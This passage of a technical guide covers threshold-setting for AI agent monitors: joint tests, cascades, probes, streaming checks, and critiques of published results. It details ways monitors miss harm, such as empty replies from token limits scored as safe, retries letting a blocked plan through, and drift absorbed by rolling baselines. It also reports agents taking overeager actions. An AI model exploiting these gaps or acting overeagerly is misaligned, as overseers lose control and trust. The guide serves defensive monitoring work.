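Separate limits are easy to act on because reviewers can see which metric set off the alarm. But each added metric raises the overall false-alarm rate. If 15 independent metrics each have a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm at each step is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%.

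The Bonferroni correction can divide a false-alarm allowance among metrics as well as among repeated checks. For an overall limit of 1%, each of the 15 metrics gets 1%/15, or 0.067%. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the metrics' separate chances, so it stays within 1% however the metrics are related. The shares don't have to be equal, so an owner could give half of the allowance to the metric that matters most.

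For normally distributed metrics with limits on both sides, the correction raises each limit from 2.58 to 3.40 standard deviations. The increase is smaller at stricter false-alarm rates. For an overall rate of 0.01% per step, a single metric would need a limit of 3.89 standard deviations, and each of 15 metrics would need 4.50.

If the metrics are independent, the exact false alarm rate for each of n metrics is 1 − (1 − overall rate)^(1/n). *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study of gearbox tests at Ford, uses this formula to set the rate for each of five charts, one per phase of the test. With an overall rate of 5%, each chart would get 1.02%, compared with 1% under Bonferroni. The difference is negligible, and Bonferroni does not require independence.

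Correlated metrics make the correction too strict. At the extreme, if all 15 metrics were copies of one, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.067% instead of the allowed 1%. The monitor would then have a 34% chance per step of detecting a shift of three standard deviations. A limit of 2.58 standard deviations would raise that chance to 66% and still keep the false-positive rate within 1%.

### Normal values in an abnormal combination

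Suppose a server's memory use and number of requests are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. One night, requests are 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, while memory use is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean. Neither value is unusual on its own, but memory use that high is unusual when there are so few requests.

To measure how unusual the pair is, the owner can break it into two independent parts:

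1. Take the request count, which is 1.5 standard deviations below its mean.
2. Predict memory from requests. The prediction is 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual value, which gives 1.5 − (−1.2) = 2.7.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of such prediction errors, √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Memory is 4.5 standard deviations higher than the request count predicts.
5. Add the squares of the two parts: 1.5² + 4.5² = 22.5.

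The total is the squared Mahalanobis distance, D². With more metrics, the owner would predict each one from all the earlier ones and add another square. The order makes no difference, and the result is always

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of current values, μ the list of means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each metric and the covariance of each pair.

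In normal operation, D² is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal values, where d is the number of metrics, so it follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. The alarm limit is a percentile of that distribution. For a 1% false-positive rate, it is the 99th percentile, which is 9.21 for two metrics, 15.1 for five and 30.6 for fifteen. The pair on the quiet server has a D² of 22.5, far above 9.21, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 77,000 readings.

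On a busy night, with both metrics at +1.5, D² would be only 2.5. If both were at +2.85, D² would be 9.0, just inside the joint limit, but separate limits with the same 1% total (2.81 each) would raise an alarm. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (Nascimento, Batista and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference geometrically. Separate limits enclose a rectangular box. A joint region can exclude points inside the box that break the usual relationship between the metrics, and include points outside it that follow the relationship.

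Accepting the second kind of point can be a mistake. A server that runs out of memory will crash even if the number of requests explains the memory use, so the owner should keep a separate limit on any metric whose level is dangerous in itself.

The Ford study applies the prediction step directly. Output torque depends on input torque, so the study fits a straight line to predict output from input and monitors the prediction error. An owner who knows that one metric depends on another can do the same and set an ordinary limit on the error.

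### Which rule detects more faults

The joint test has an advantage when a fault breaks a correlation between metrics. Using independent metrics removes that advantage and allows a fairer comparison of how the two rules combine evidence. The table gives the chance of an alarm at a single step when each rule has an overall false-positive rate of 1% across all metrics.

| Fault | Number of metrics | Separate limits | Joint test |
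|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations in one metric | 5 | 47% | 38% |
| 3 standard deviations in one metric | 15 | 35% | 20% |
| 1.5 standard deviations in every metric | 5 | 25% | 51% |
| 1.5 standard deviations in every metric | 15 | 35% | 94% |

Separate limits detect a large shift in one metric better than the joint test does, because the joint test adds the noise of the unaffected metrics to the sum. The joint test is better at detecting small shifts in many metrics. If the fault lasts and readings are independent, the five-metric monitor takes an average of four steps with separate limits to detect the shift that affects all five metrics, and two steps with the joint test.

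Adding metrics that a fault does not affect makes both rules worse. Adding ten such metrics to the first five cuts the joint test's chance of detecting the fault in one metric by almost half.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares a joint test with separate limits on each metric when the number of metrics is very large. The joint test is essentially the best possible if a fault shifts more than about √p of p independent metrics by equal amounts, and separate limits are essentially the best possible if it shifts fewer than about p^(1/4). For 10,000 metrics, these boundaries are 100 and 10. If only one of the 10,000 shifts, it must shift by on the order of 10 standard deviations for the joint test to detect it, but only about 4.3 for separate limits to do so.

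Between the two boundaries, a third rule, "higher criticism", can detect faults that both of the other rules miss. It counts how many metrics exceed each possible level, compares each count with the number expected by chance, and raises an alarm if the largest excess is too big. These results hold in the limit of many metrics, so with 5 or 15 metrics a direct calculation like the one in the table is more reliable.

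An owner who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect can run both rules and give each half of the allowance. With five metrics, the combination detects at least 39% of faults that affect a single metric and at least 42% of faults that affect all five. Both figures are at most nine percentage points below the better rule for that kind of fault. When only the joint test raises an alarm, reviewers also need to see each metric's contribution to D², because they can't identify the cause from the total.

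### Covariance from too few records

The chi-square limit assumes that the owner knows the true means and covariances. Estimates from a small sample make new records look more unusual than they are. With 15 metrics and 50 calibration records, the limit of 30.6 would give false alarms on about 19% of new records on average, instead of 1%. With 1,000 calibration records, the rate would be about 1.2%. The correct limit for new records comes from the F distribution and is about 56 for 50 calibration records.

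Records that supplied the estimates need a lower limit, because each of them pulls the mean and covariance toward itself. The Ford study uses a formula for this case:

limit = ((m − 1)²/m) × (upper percentile of a beta distribution),

where m is the number of records. For 50 records and 15 metrics, this gives about 26. A beta distribution never exceeds 1, so no record in the calibration set can have a D² above 49²/50, or 48. An owner who searched old records for faults with the limit of 56 would never find one.

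If there are more metrics than records, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse and D² is undefined. One remedy is shrinkage, for example moving all the estimated correlations part of the way toward zero. Another is to reduce the number of metrics. The Ford study had data from 502 gearboxes but many sensor readings for each, so it compressed the readings into a few features before calculating D².

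### Faults in the calibration data

Faulty calibration data harms a joint limit more than a limit on a single metric, because it changes the estimated correlations as well as the variances. Suppose 10% of the server's calibration records come from a leak like the one above, with requests around −1.5 and memory around +1.5. This combination then counts as fairly normal under the estimated covariance matrix, and D² for the typical leak falls from 22.5 to 6.0, below the limit of 9.21.

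A more severe leak would not stand out either. If a share ε of the calibration records comes from one fault, D² at the centre of that fault cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, however far the fault is from normal operation. If the share is 10%, the maximum is 9. The share needed to hide a fault completely falls as the number of metrics grows, from about 6% with five metrics to about 3% with fifteen.

Before estimating the baseline, the Ford study removes gearboxes that failed inspection. This works only for known faults. Robust estimators, such as the minimum covariance determinant, instead calculate the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data, so a minority of faulty records has little influence.

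### Metrics that don't follow a bell curve

Nascimento and colleagues point out that the usual joint test assumes that metrics are normally distributed, which is rare in practice, and that readings are independent over time. Heavy tails, which produce more extreme values than a normal distribution, can raise the false-alarm rate considerably. If five metrics jointly follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the limit meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate gives 5%.

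Counts that are nearly always zero cause a different problem. Suppose 0.5% of harmless agent sessions contain one refused command and the rest contain none. The standard deviation of this count is about 0.07, so a single refusal is 14 standard deviations above the mean. Every such session would trigger an alarm, so this metric alone would use up half of a 1% false-alarm allowance.

Transforming the metrics to make them look more normal can help, but then the results are no longer in the original units. Nascimento and colleagues instead use a copula, which is a function that describes how metrics depend on one another separately from the shape of each metric's own distribution. Their method works as follows:

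1. Fit a suitable distribution to each metric.
2. Convert each value to its percentile in that distribution.
3. Fit a copula to the percentiles.
4. Multiply the copula density by the densities of the separate metrics, which gives the joint density of each record.
5. Simulate many records from the fitted model, and set the limit at the density that only 1% of them fall below.

The monitor raises an alarm when a new record's density is below the limit. This method allows for curved relationships between metrics and skewed distributions, and still gives one number per record. But the owner must choose a family of copulas, and the false-alarm rate depends on that choice. The researchers select the family with a standard measure of fit, then test whether it describes the data adequately.

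An owner who only needs to control false alarms can use a simpler method, which is to treat D² like any other score, calculate it on harmless records not used to estimate the covariance, and apply the rank rule for fixed thresholds. The resulting limit accounts for both heavy tails and estimation error, but it does not recover the recall lost when the covariance is badly estimated.

### Adding up evidence on many metrics

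A joint test on single readings is slow to detect small lasting shifts, just as a single-metric threshold is. The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average, or MEWMA, first smooths the metrics:

new average = κ × new reading + (1 − κ) × old average.

It then calculates D² for the average instead of the reading. *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026), a paper on monitoring structures for damage, says that κ is usually between 0.1 and 0.3 for small shifts. When κ is 1, the method is the ordinary joint test.

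With κ at 0.2, the long-run variance of the average is one-ninth that of a single reading, so a lasting shift of half a standard deviation in every metric eventually counts as much as a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in a single reading. The average covers about 90% of the distance to its new level in ten readings. Successive averages overlap, so the owner should set the limit from the average run length, not from a chi-square table.

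CUSUM also extends to several metrics, using the likelihood ratio of all their values together. If five independent metrics each shift by one standard deviation, the divergence D in the delay law is five times that of one metric. At an average run length of 10,000 readings, the law gives a delay of about 4 readings instead of 18.

To get this benefit, the owner has to know what the fault looks like in every metric. Malinas, Song and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection*, analyse a CUSUM that estimates the fault's mean and covariance from a sliding window of recent readings. In their limit, the delay follows

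delay ≈ ln(average run length) / (D − estimation error),

where the estimation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of faulty readings and the estimated one. Suppose a fault shifts one of 15 metrics by one standard deviation, so D is 0.5. Estimating 15 means from 30 faulty readings gives an average error of 15/(2 × 30) = 0.25, even if the covariance is known. The delay doubles, from about 18 readings to 37. With a window of 15 readings, the error would equal D and the sum would not rise on average at all.

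Malinas and colleagues prove that a particular kind of shrinkage gives the shortest delay in this limit among all shrinkage estimators, including the ordinary sample covariance. The paper contains no experiments, and its conditions are far from ordinary use because the window has to grow more slowly than the square root of ln(average run length), which is only about 3 for a run length of 10,000. The formula explains why extra metrics can slow detection, but simulation predicts the delay better.

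### Shukla's adaptive monitor for agents

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, combines separate and joint limits in one monitor for AI agents, called Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM). It tracks about 15 metrics in four steps:

1. Convert each metric to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its mean, using a rolling window of 80 values.
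2. Combine the z-scores into five scores, for capability and efficiency, robustness, safety and ethics, human trust, and economic impact.
3. Update a moving average of each of the five scores, with a weight of 0.25 on the current one. Raise an alarm if a score differs from its average by more than k standard deviations.
4. Calculate D² for the five scores together, and raise an alarm if it exceeds 15.1, the 1% chi-square limit.

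Combining metrics into five scores keeps the covariance matrix small, but it can hide a fault in one metric. If a score averages three independent metrics, a shift of three standard deviations in one of them becomes a shift of 1.7 standard deviations in the score.

Shukla tested AMDM on simulated workflows in which several agents modernised software, checked data quality or wrote credit-risk memos. The simulations included four kinds of fault: agents drifting from their goal, unsafe outputs, sudden negative feedback from users, and jumps in cost. The table gives the mean results for goal drift over ten runs, with standard errors.

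| Method | Detection delay | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static limit on each metric | 12.3 ± 1.4 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving-average limits only | 9.8 ± 1.1 seconds | 2.8% |
| Joint test only | 10.1 ± 1.3 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 ± 0.9 seconds | 0.9% |

Compared with static limits, AMDM cut the detection delay by more than half and the false-positive rate by four-fifths. For unsafe outputs, the delay fell from 11.7 to 4.2 seconds. Shukla also reports that performance was stable for weights on the current score from 0.15 to 0.35 and windows of 40 to 120 values, and that the monitor added less than 3% overhead to running the agents.

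The difference in delay between AMDM and static limits is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. There are other reasons to doubt the size of the improvement.

### Problems with the AMDM results

The table compares delays at four different false-positive rates, so it does not show how much faster AMDM is at the same rate. If the figures are right, a matched comparison would favour AMDM even more, because the other methods would need stricter and slower limits to reach 0.9%. But the 0.9% is hard to explain. AMDM raises an alarm when either of its two tests does, and those tests alone had false-positive rates of 2.8% and 3.1%. With unchanged limits, AMDM's rate should therefore be at least 3.1%. Requiring both tests to agree could lower the rate, but the combination would then be at least as slow as the slower test. Shukla must have used different limits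 or inputs for the separate tests, or counted false positives in another way, but does not explain which.

A second comparison in the paper matches the methods more closely. Under gradual drift, AMDM detected 90% of faults at a 10% false-positive rate, with a delay 22% shorter than that of the moving-average limits, compared with 43% shorter in the table.

The text also doesn't match the table. In the text, AMDM's gain over static limits is 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all kinds of fault, but in the table it is 6.7 seconds for goal drift and 7.5 seconds for unsafe outputs. The text's range for the gain over moving-average limits, 1.6 to 3.3 seconds, also doesn't include the table's figure of 4.2 seconds.

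The paper also doesn't report recall at the 0.9% false-positive rate. In its ROC curves, which cover all four kinds of fault, AMDM has a 7.5% false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is lower than the 18.6% for static limits, 12.2% for moving-average limits and 10.4% for the joint test. But if each of the assumed platform's million daily actions counted as one step, a 7.5% rate would mean about 75,000 false alarms a day. Even a 0.9% rate would mean 9,000, nine times the review budget.

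The method has a flaw that affects how an owner should set k. AMDM updates each moving average with the current score before comparing the two. If S is the score, θ the average and λ the weight on the current score, then

S(t) − θ(t) = (1 − λ) × (S(t) − θ(t−1)).

With a weight of 0.25, every deviation shrinks by a quarter, so a score four standard deviations from the previous average counts as only three. Choosing k from recorded harmless data, as Shukla recommends, corrects for this, but taking k from a normal distribution table would set the limit higher than intended.

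The joint test has the same problem, because AMDM also updates the mean and covariance before calculating D². The paper doesn't give the weight of the current score in that update. If the weight were also 0.25, D² could never exceed about 4, and the joint test would never raise an alarm, so Shukla presumably used a much smaller weight.

AMDM's moving average is poorly suited to detecting gradual drift, although Shukla credits it with doing so. AMDM subtracts the average from the score, so small lasting shifts disappear, whereas they build up in MEWMA because it compares its average with a fixed normal level. If a score rises steadily, AMDM's deviation settles at three times the rise per step. Noise aside, the score would have to rise by one standard deviation at every step to reach a limit of three standard deviations. The rolling z-scores also absorb slow changes. *From Admission to Invariants*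 (2026) measured this effect in a simpler agent monitor with a rolling reference. During a gradual change in the agent's use of tools, the anomaly score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 as the reference adapted.

Shukla reports no separate results for AMDM in real use. The delays and false-positive rates in the table come from the simulations. Shukla also had two weeks of logs from a workplace assistant, with 8,400 events, and two people labelled the anomalies independently and mostly agreed, but the paper gives no separate results for these logs. Shukla discusses three business deployments only to list what their published accounts left out, such as fairness and user trust, and does not run AMDM on them.

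Shukla's preprint has since appeared in a journal. No other team seems to have published a replication, although Shukla says the code and anonymised logs are public.

An owner considering a design like this can run a fairer test on the monitor's own data. The owner would first run the static limits, the moving-average limits, the joint test and the combination on the same recorded harmless streams, adjusting them until all four raise the same number of false alarms a week. The owner can then replay known faults through all four and compare their delays and misses. The test should include at least one slow fault and one that affects only a single metric, because AMDM's design is most likely to miss those.

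## Using a fast first check and a slower second check

The most accurate monitors are often too slow or expensive to run on every action. An owner can instead run a fast, inexpensive check on every action and a more accurate one only on the actions the first check flags. This arrangement is called a cascade. In its simplest version, the monitor raises an alarm only if both checks flag the action.

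### Error rates and latency with two checks

A harmful action has to pass through both checks to trigger an alarm, so

recall = first check's recall × share of flagged harmful actions that the second check also flags.

The false-positive rate follows the same rule for harmless actions. A second check can only lower the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so it is worth adding when it removes many more false alarms than correct ones.

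If each check has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, together they have 81% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate. On the assumed platform, false alarms would drop from about 10,000 a day to 100, but the monitor would miss 9 more harmful actions.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for security testing, warns that errors are often not independent, because two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second check repeated the first check's verdict on half of the actions it received, the false-positive rate would be 0.5%, or about 5,000 false alarms a day. The owner therefore has to measure the second check on actions that the first check flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

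The mean computing latency is

first check's time + flagged share × second check's time.

A two-check cascade meets the delay limit only if it can finish checking a flagged action in time. If the first check takes 0.3 seconds and flags 8.5% of actions, and the second takes 4 seconds, the mean across all actions is 0.64 seconds. But flagged actions, which include most of the harmful ones, take 4.3 seconds. Under Microsoft's default from the first section, where the action runs after one second without an answer, every flagged action would run before the second check finished, even though the mean is under one second.

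An owner who needs faster results can run both checks at once, but this gives up the savings in computation. Leong measured median times of 0.67 and 1.15 seconds for two language models that score prompts. Running one after the other took 1.83 seconds, and Leong estimates that running them at the same time would take about 1.2 seconds.

### Harm that the first check lets through

The second check runs only on what the first check flags, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first check's. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a low-compute first check for a model that finds pop-up overlays on web pages. When the first check halved the number of pages sent to the main model, the cascade missed about a third of the real overlays. The paper recommends running the main model on every page, except when the system is overloaded.

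A first check may also do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested cascades on malicious web requests, including types of attack that were absent from the training data. Each first check forwarded the top 20% of traffic to a more expensive model, and each cascade flagged about 5% of harmless requests. For one new type, attempts to reach files outside a permitted folder, the results were:

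| First check | Attacks flagged by the cascade |
|---|---|
| Simple model of short text sequences | 19% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| Rules that used no attack data | 97% |
| None (the expensive model saw everything) | 99% |

The cascade that used the rules flagged only 29% of recent attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of these requests a score of zero. An owner should therefore test the first check separately on each type of attack, including types left out of its training.

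### The two checks in Claude Code's auto mode

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode uses one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for both checks. In the first check, the model answers yes or no in a single token (a word or piece of a word), without reasoning. If that answer flags the action, the model receives the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully. The software can reuse nearly all of its processing of the input from the first check, so the extra time is mostly spent on reasoning.

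Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| | False-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check clears (8.5 − 0.4)/8.5, or about 95%, of the first check's false alarms. It also lowers recall on overeager actions from 93.4% to 83%, because it wrongly clears about 11% of those it receives. It wrongly clears about 4% of the synthetic thefts it receives.

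These results suggest that two prompts to one model can differ enough to be useful, at least when only one asks for reasoning. But the reasoning can also lead the model to a wrong conclusion. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm.

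At these rates, the first check would flag about 85,000 harmless and 93 harmful actions a day on the assumed platform. After the second check, about 4,000 harmless and 83 harmful actions would remain, and precision would rise from 0.1% to 2%. The human review budget from earlier allows a false-positive rate of about 0.091%, so the second check would have to clear 98.9% of the first check's false alarms.

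The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents only about 9 misses in 52. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 11% loss at the second check is even less certain. It amounts to about 5 of 49 actions, which gives an interval of roughly 4% to 22%. (Since 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

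The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the classifier might catch a larger or smaller share of those.

### Why a refusal allows more false alarms

Auto mode returns each refusal to the agent, so the agent usually has to retry once after a false alarm. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

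At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing harmful would reach its twentieth refusal after about 5,000 checked actions. With the first check alone, at 8.5%, it would reach it after about 235. The second check therefore allows long sessions to run without interruptions.

An agent's next attempt often resembles the one just refused, so one false refusal makes another more likely. If false refusals were independent, three in a row would be extremely rare. Suppose instead that each retry has a 20% chance of another false refusal. Then 4% of false refusals lead to three in a row. A session with 500 checked actions has two false refusals on average, so about 8% of such sessions would stop because of three consecutive false refusals.

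Under the cost rule from earlier, a cheaper response to an alarm can lower the threshold substantially. With a false alarm at $5 and a miss at $5,000, the bell-curve monitor needed a threshold of 2.15 and had 44% recall. If the response is a retry that costs $0.50, the threshold falls to 1.0 and recall rises to 84%. However, the false-positive rate is 16% at that threshold, so the agent would reach twenty refusals after about 125 actions. The owner would have to include the cost of those interruptions or change the stopping rule.

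Retries also give a harmful plan more chances to succeed. If an agent kept attempting equally harmful actions and the classifier blocked each one with probability 83%, independently, the chance that at least one got through before three refusals in a row would be

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%,

compared with 17% if the first refusal ended the session. The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, and a classifier that blocks one attempt will tend to block similar ones. Still, an owner might want to call the user after a single refusal when the blocked action is irreversible.

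### When the monitor runs out of tokens

Owners often limit how many tokens a language-model monitor can produce, to save money and keep latency low. A reasoning model works through a problem in hidden text before it answers, and this text counts toward the limit. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it returns an empty reply.

Leong found this problem in a test of 31 language models with a limit of 16 tokens. Twelve seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, in several cases because they had returned nothing and Leong's software had recorded the empty replies as the highest danger score.

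In a follow-up, three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each scored 100 prompts. With 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With 500 tokens, they returned 299 valid scores out of 300 and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

The token limit a model needs can depend on the prompt. On harmless prompts, o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time. On harmful prompts with added text designed to fool a classifier, it needed about 117. According to Leong's fitted curves, a limit of 59 tokens would give valid scores for 90% of the harmless prompts but only about 6% of the harmful ones. An owner who tested that limit only on harmless traffic could wrongly conclude that it was high enough. Leong measured these curves only for o3, and the harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones in length, so the gap may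 not come from their harmfulness.

The effect on a cascade depends on how the software treats a missing score. Suppose auto mode's second check returned scores for 90% of the harmless actions it received and 6% of the harmful ones.

| Missing score counts as | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful | 93% | 1.2% |

If missing scores counted as safe, the monitor would be nearly useless, but the number of false alarms would look normal. If they counted as harmful, false alarms would triple, and the owner would probably notice the problem.

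A missing score should therefore never count as safe. In *HydroJEV* (2026), a study of a cascade that looks for attacks and faults in water networks, a case always goes to a slower reviewer if the fast check fails to return a result. An agent's monitor could hold the action and try again with a higher token limit, though this doesn't always work. In one of Leong's tests with a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. The owner should also record the share of missing scores separately for harmful and harmless test cases.

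### Probes as a first check

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes text. Because the model has already computed these values, running a probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a probe to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, the first check was a language model that used a third as much compute as the second check and sent it about 10% of exchanges. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the average total was 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, with 77% used by the first check. Reducing the first check's compute could therefore save much more than sending fewer exchanges to the second.

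The new version runs a probe first and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Relative compute drops to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction, matching the one the researchers report. The new system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of their original single classifier, partly because the larger classifier itself became more efficient.

In a month of tests on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, or about 1% of those the probe had passed to the classifier. Some of these flags were presumably correct, so false alarms made up less than 0.05% of traffic. The final score is a weighted sum, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. A strong signal from the probe can therefore outweigh an uncertain result from the classifier, which may reduce the number of correct alarms lost at the second check.

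Recall on real traffic is unknown, so the researchers paid people to attack the system. The attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, we would expect 1.7 here, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the large saving made the system weaker.

Google uses probes for a similar purpose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared how well a probe and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

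| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Misses on attacks rewritten as stories | 42% | 21% |

The two monitors have different weaknesses, so combining them can help. The researchers' cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. Below the lower one, the prompt counts as harmless, and above the upper one, the probe raises an alarm by itself. Only prompts between the two go to the language model. Recall is then

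share of harmful prompts above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × language model's recall on those.

Suppose the probe flags 30% of harmful prompts and 0.01% of harmless ones on its own, and sends another 60% of harmful prompts and 8% of harmless ones to the language model. If the language model flags 90% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones it receives, recall is 30% + 60% × 90% = 84% and the false-positive rate is 0.01% + 8% × 1% = 0.09%. The language model doesn't review prompts above the probe's upper threshold, so it can't dismiss the clearest cases. It also can't correct the probe's false alarms there, so the threshold has to be strict.

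Kramár and colleagues report that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower combined error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Their combined error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses, so an owner with other priorities would need different thresholds.

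*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead sends the second monitor the cases closest to the median probe score, then averages the two monitors' scores. This rule would work badly on the assumed platform, where harm is so rare that almost all actions near the median are ordinary and the suspicious ones rank near the top.

### Stopping a reply while the model is writing it

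A monitor can also check a reply as the model writes it and stop the reply partway through. How much this slows the reply depends on whether the model waits for each check. *SentGuard* (2026) split replies of 160 tokens into 16 chunks, each of which took 36 milliseconds to check. Waiting for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. When the model kept writing during the checks, with the unchecked text held in a buffer, the checks added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model would finish a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so the checks would fall behind.

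*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every token. It takes about 24 milliseconds per token when it handles 64 replies at once, so it can keep up with models that write about 42 tokens a second.

If a monitor had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless token, independently of the others, a harmless 400-token reply would have a 33% chance of being cut off. Requiring two flagged tokens in a row would reduce this to about 0.04%. The real reduction is smaller because errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated. Anthropic's probe uses a moving average of its scores for the same purpose.

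In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on complete replies, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. When they applied the same kind of classifier to each reply as it grew, it wrongly flagged 37%. A version trained to judge unfinished text wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and caught 97% of harmful ones.

Their monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens in total. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision increased from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. On average, the monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens. The harmful replies in the dataset average about 415 words, so a user might have seen roughly 75 words by then. This count starts at the beginning of the reply, so it doesn't show how much of that text was harmful.

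*Run One, Get Two* (2026) measures detection delay from the start of the harmful text. It compares its monitor, ToRA, with two others on 813 unsafe replies.

| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 5% false-alarm rate | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Median delay at 5%, in tokens | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Median delay at 1%, in tokens | 8.3 | 17 | 12 |

For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the stricter false-alarm limit more than doubled the delay. Its delay may be longer than ToRA's partly because it waits for two unsafe tokens in a row, while ToRA requires only one. The ranking also depends on the test, since SingProbe did best on another set of replies.

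Recall isn't enough to judge such a monitor. A trial version of ToRA, trained without labels for where the harm begins, caught 85.0% of unsafe replies at the 5% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the final version. But its median delay was 25 tokens, compared with 5 for the final version.

A monitor could also stop a reply before any harmful text appears. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be. For each partial reply in the training data, they generated several continuations, scored each one's harmfulness, and used the average score as the target. They tested the monitor on the same 813 replies, counting a stop as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harm began.

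| | New monitor | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on harmless replies that resemble harmful ones | 4.5% | 4.6% |

Prediction reduced misses at about the same false-positive rate. But in 91% of the test replies, the harm began in the first sentence, so the test shows little about replies that turn harmful later.

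An owner can check whether a monitor stops replies early enough by cutting off each reply at the flagged token and judging whether the text before it is already harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) did this for attacks that only the output monitor had blocked. A language model classified 117 of the shortened replies as harmful. A count of blocked replies would have included all 117 as successes.

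## Justifying the threshold and checking it in service

The person who set a threshold may have left by the time a missed attack leads someone to question it. The owner should therefore record the reasons for the threshold in enough detail for a newcomer to repeat the calculation and notice when an assumption no longer holds.

### A specimen justification

The example below is for a monitor on the assumed platform that runs alongside the agents and sends its alarms to reviewers. A separate blocking monitor handles actions that would cause immediate damage. The test results are fictional, but they fit the bell-curve model if harmful actions score on average about 4.4 standard deviations above harmless ones.

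| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monitored population | All agent actions, about 1,000,000 a day in 2,000 sessions |
| Unit of counting | One tool call (a chain of joined commands counts as one) |
| Base rate | About 100 harmful actions a day, or 0.01% |
| Delay limit | 18 minutes from when an agent starts to collect customer records |
| Review budget | 950 alarms a day, which keeps the average wait under 15 minutes |
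| Threshold | 3.18, static |
| Calibration data | 100,000 harmless actions, 3 to 16 August 2026, current agent version |
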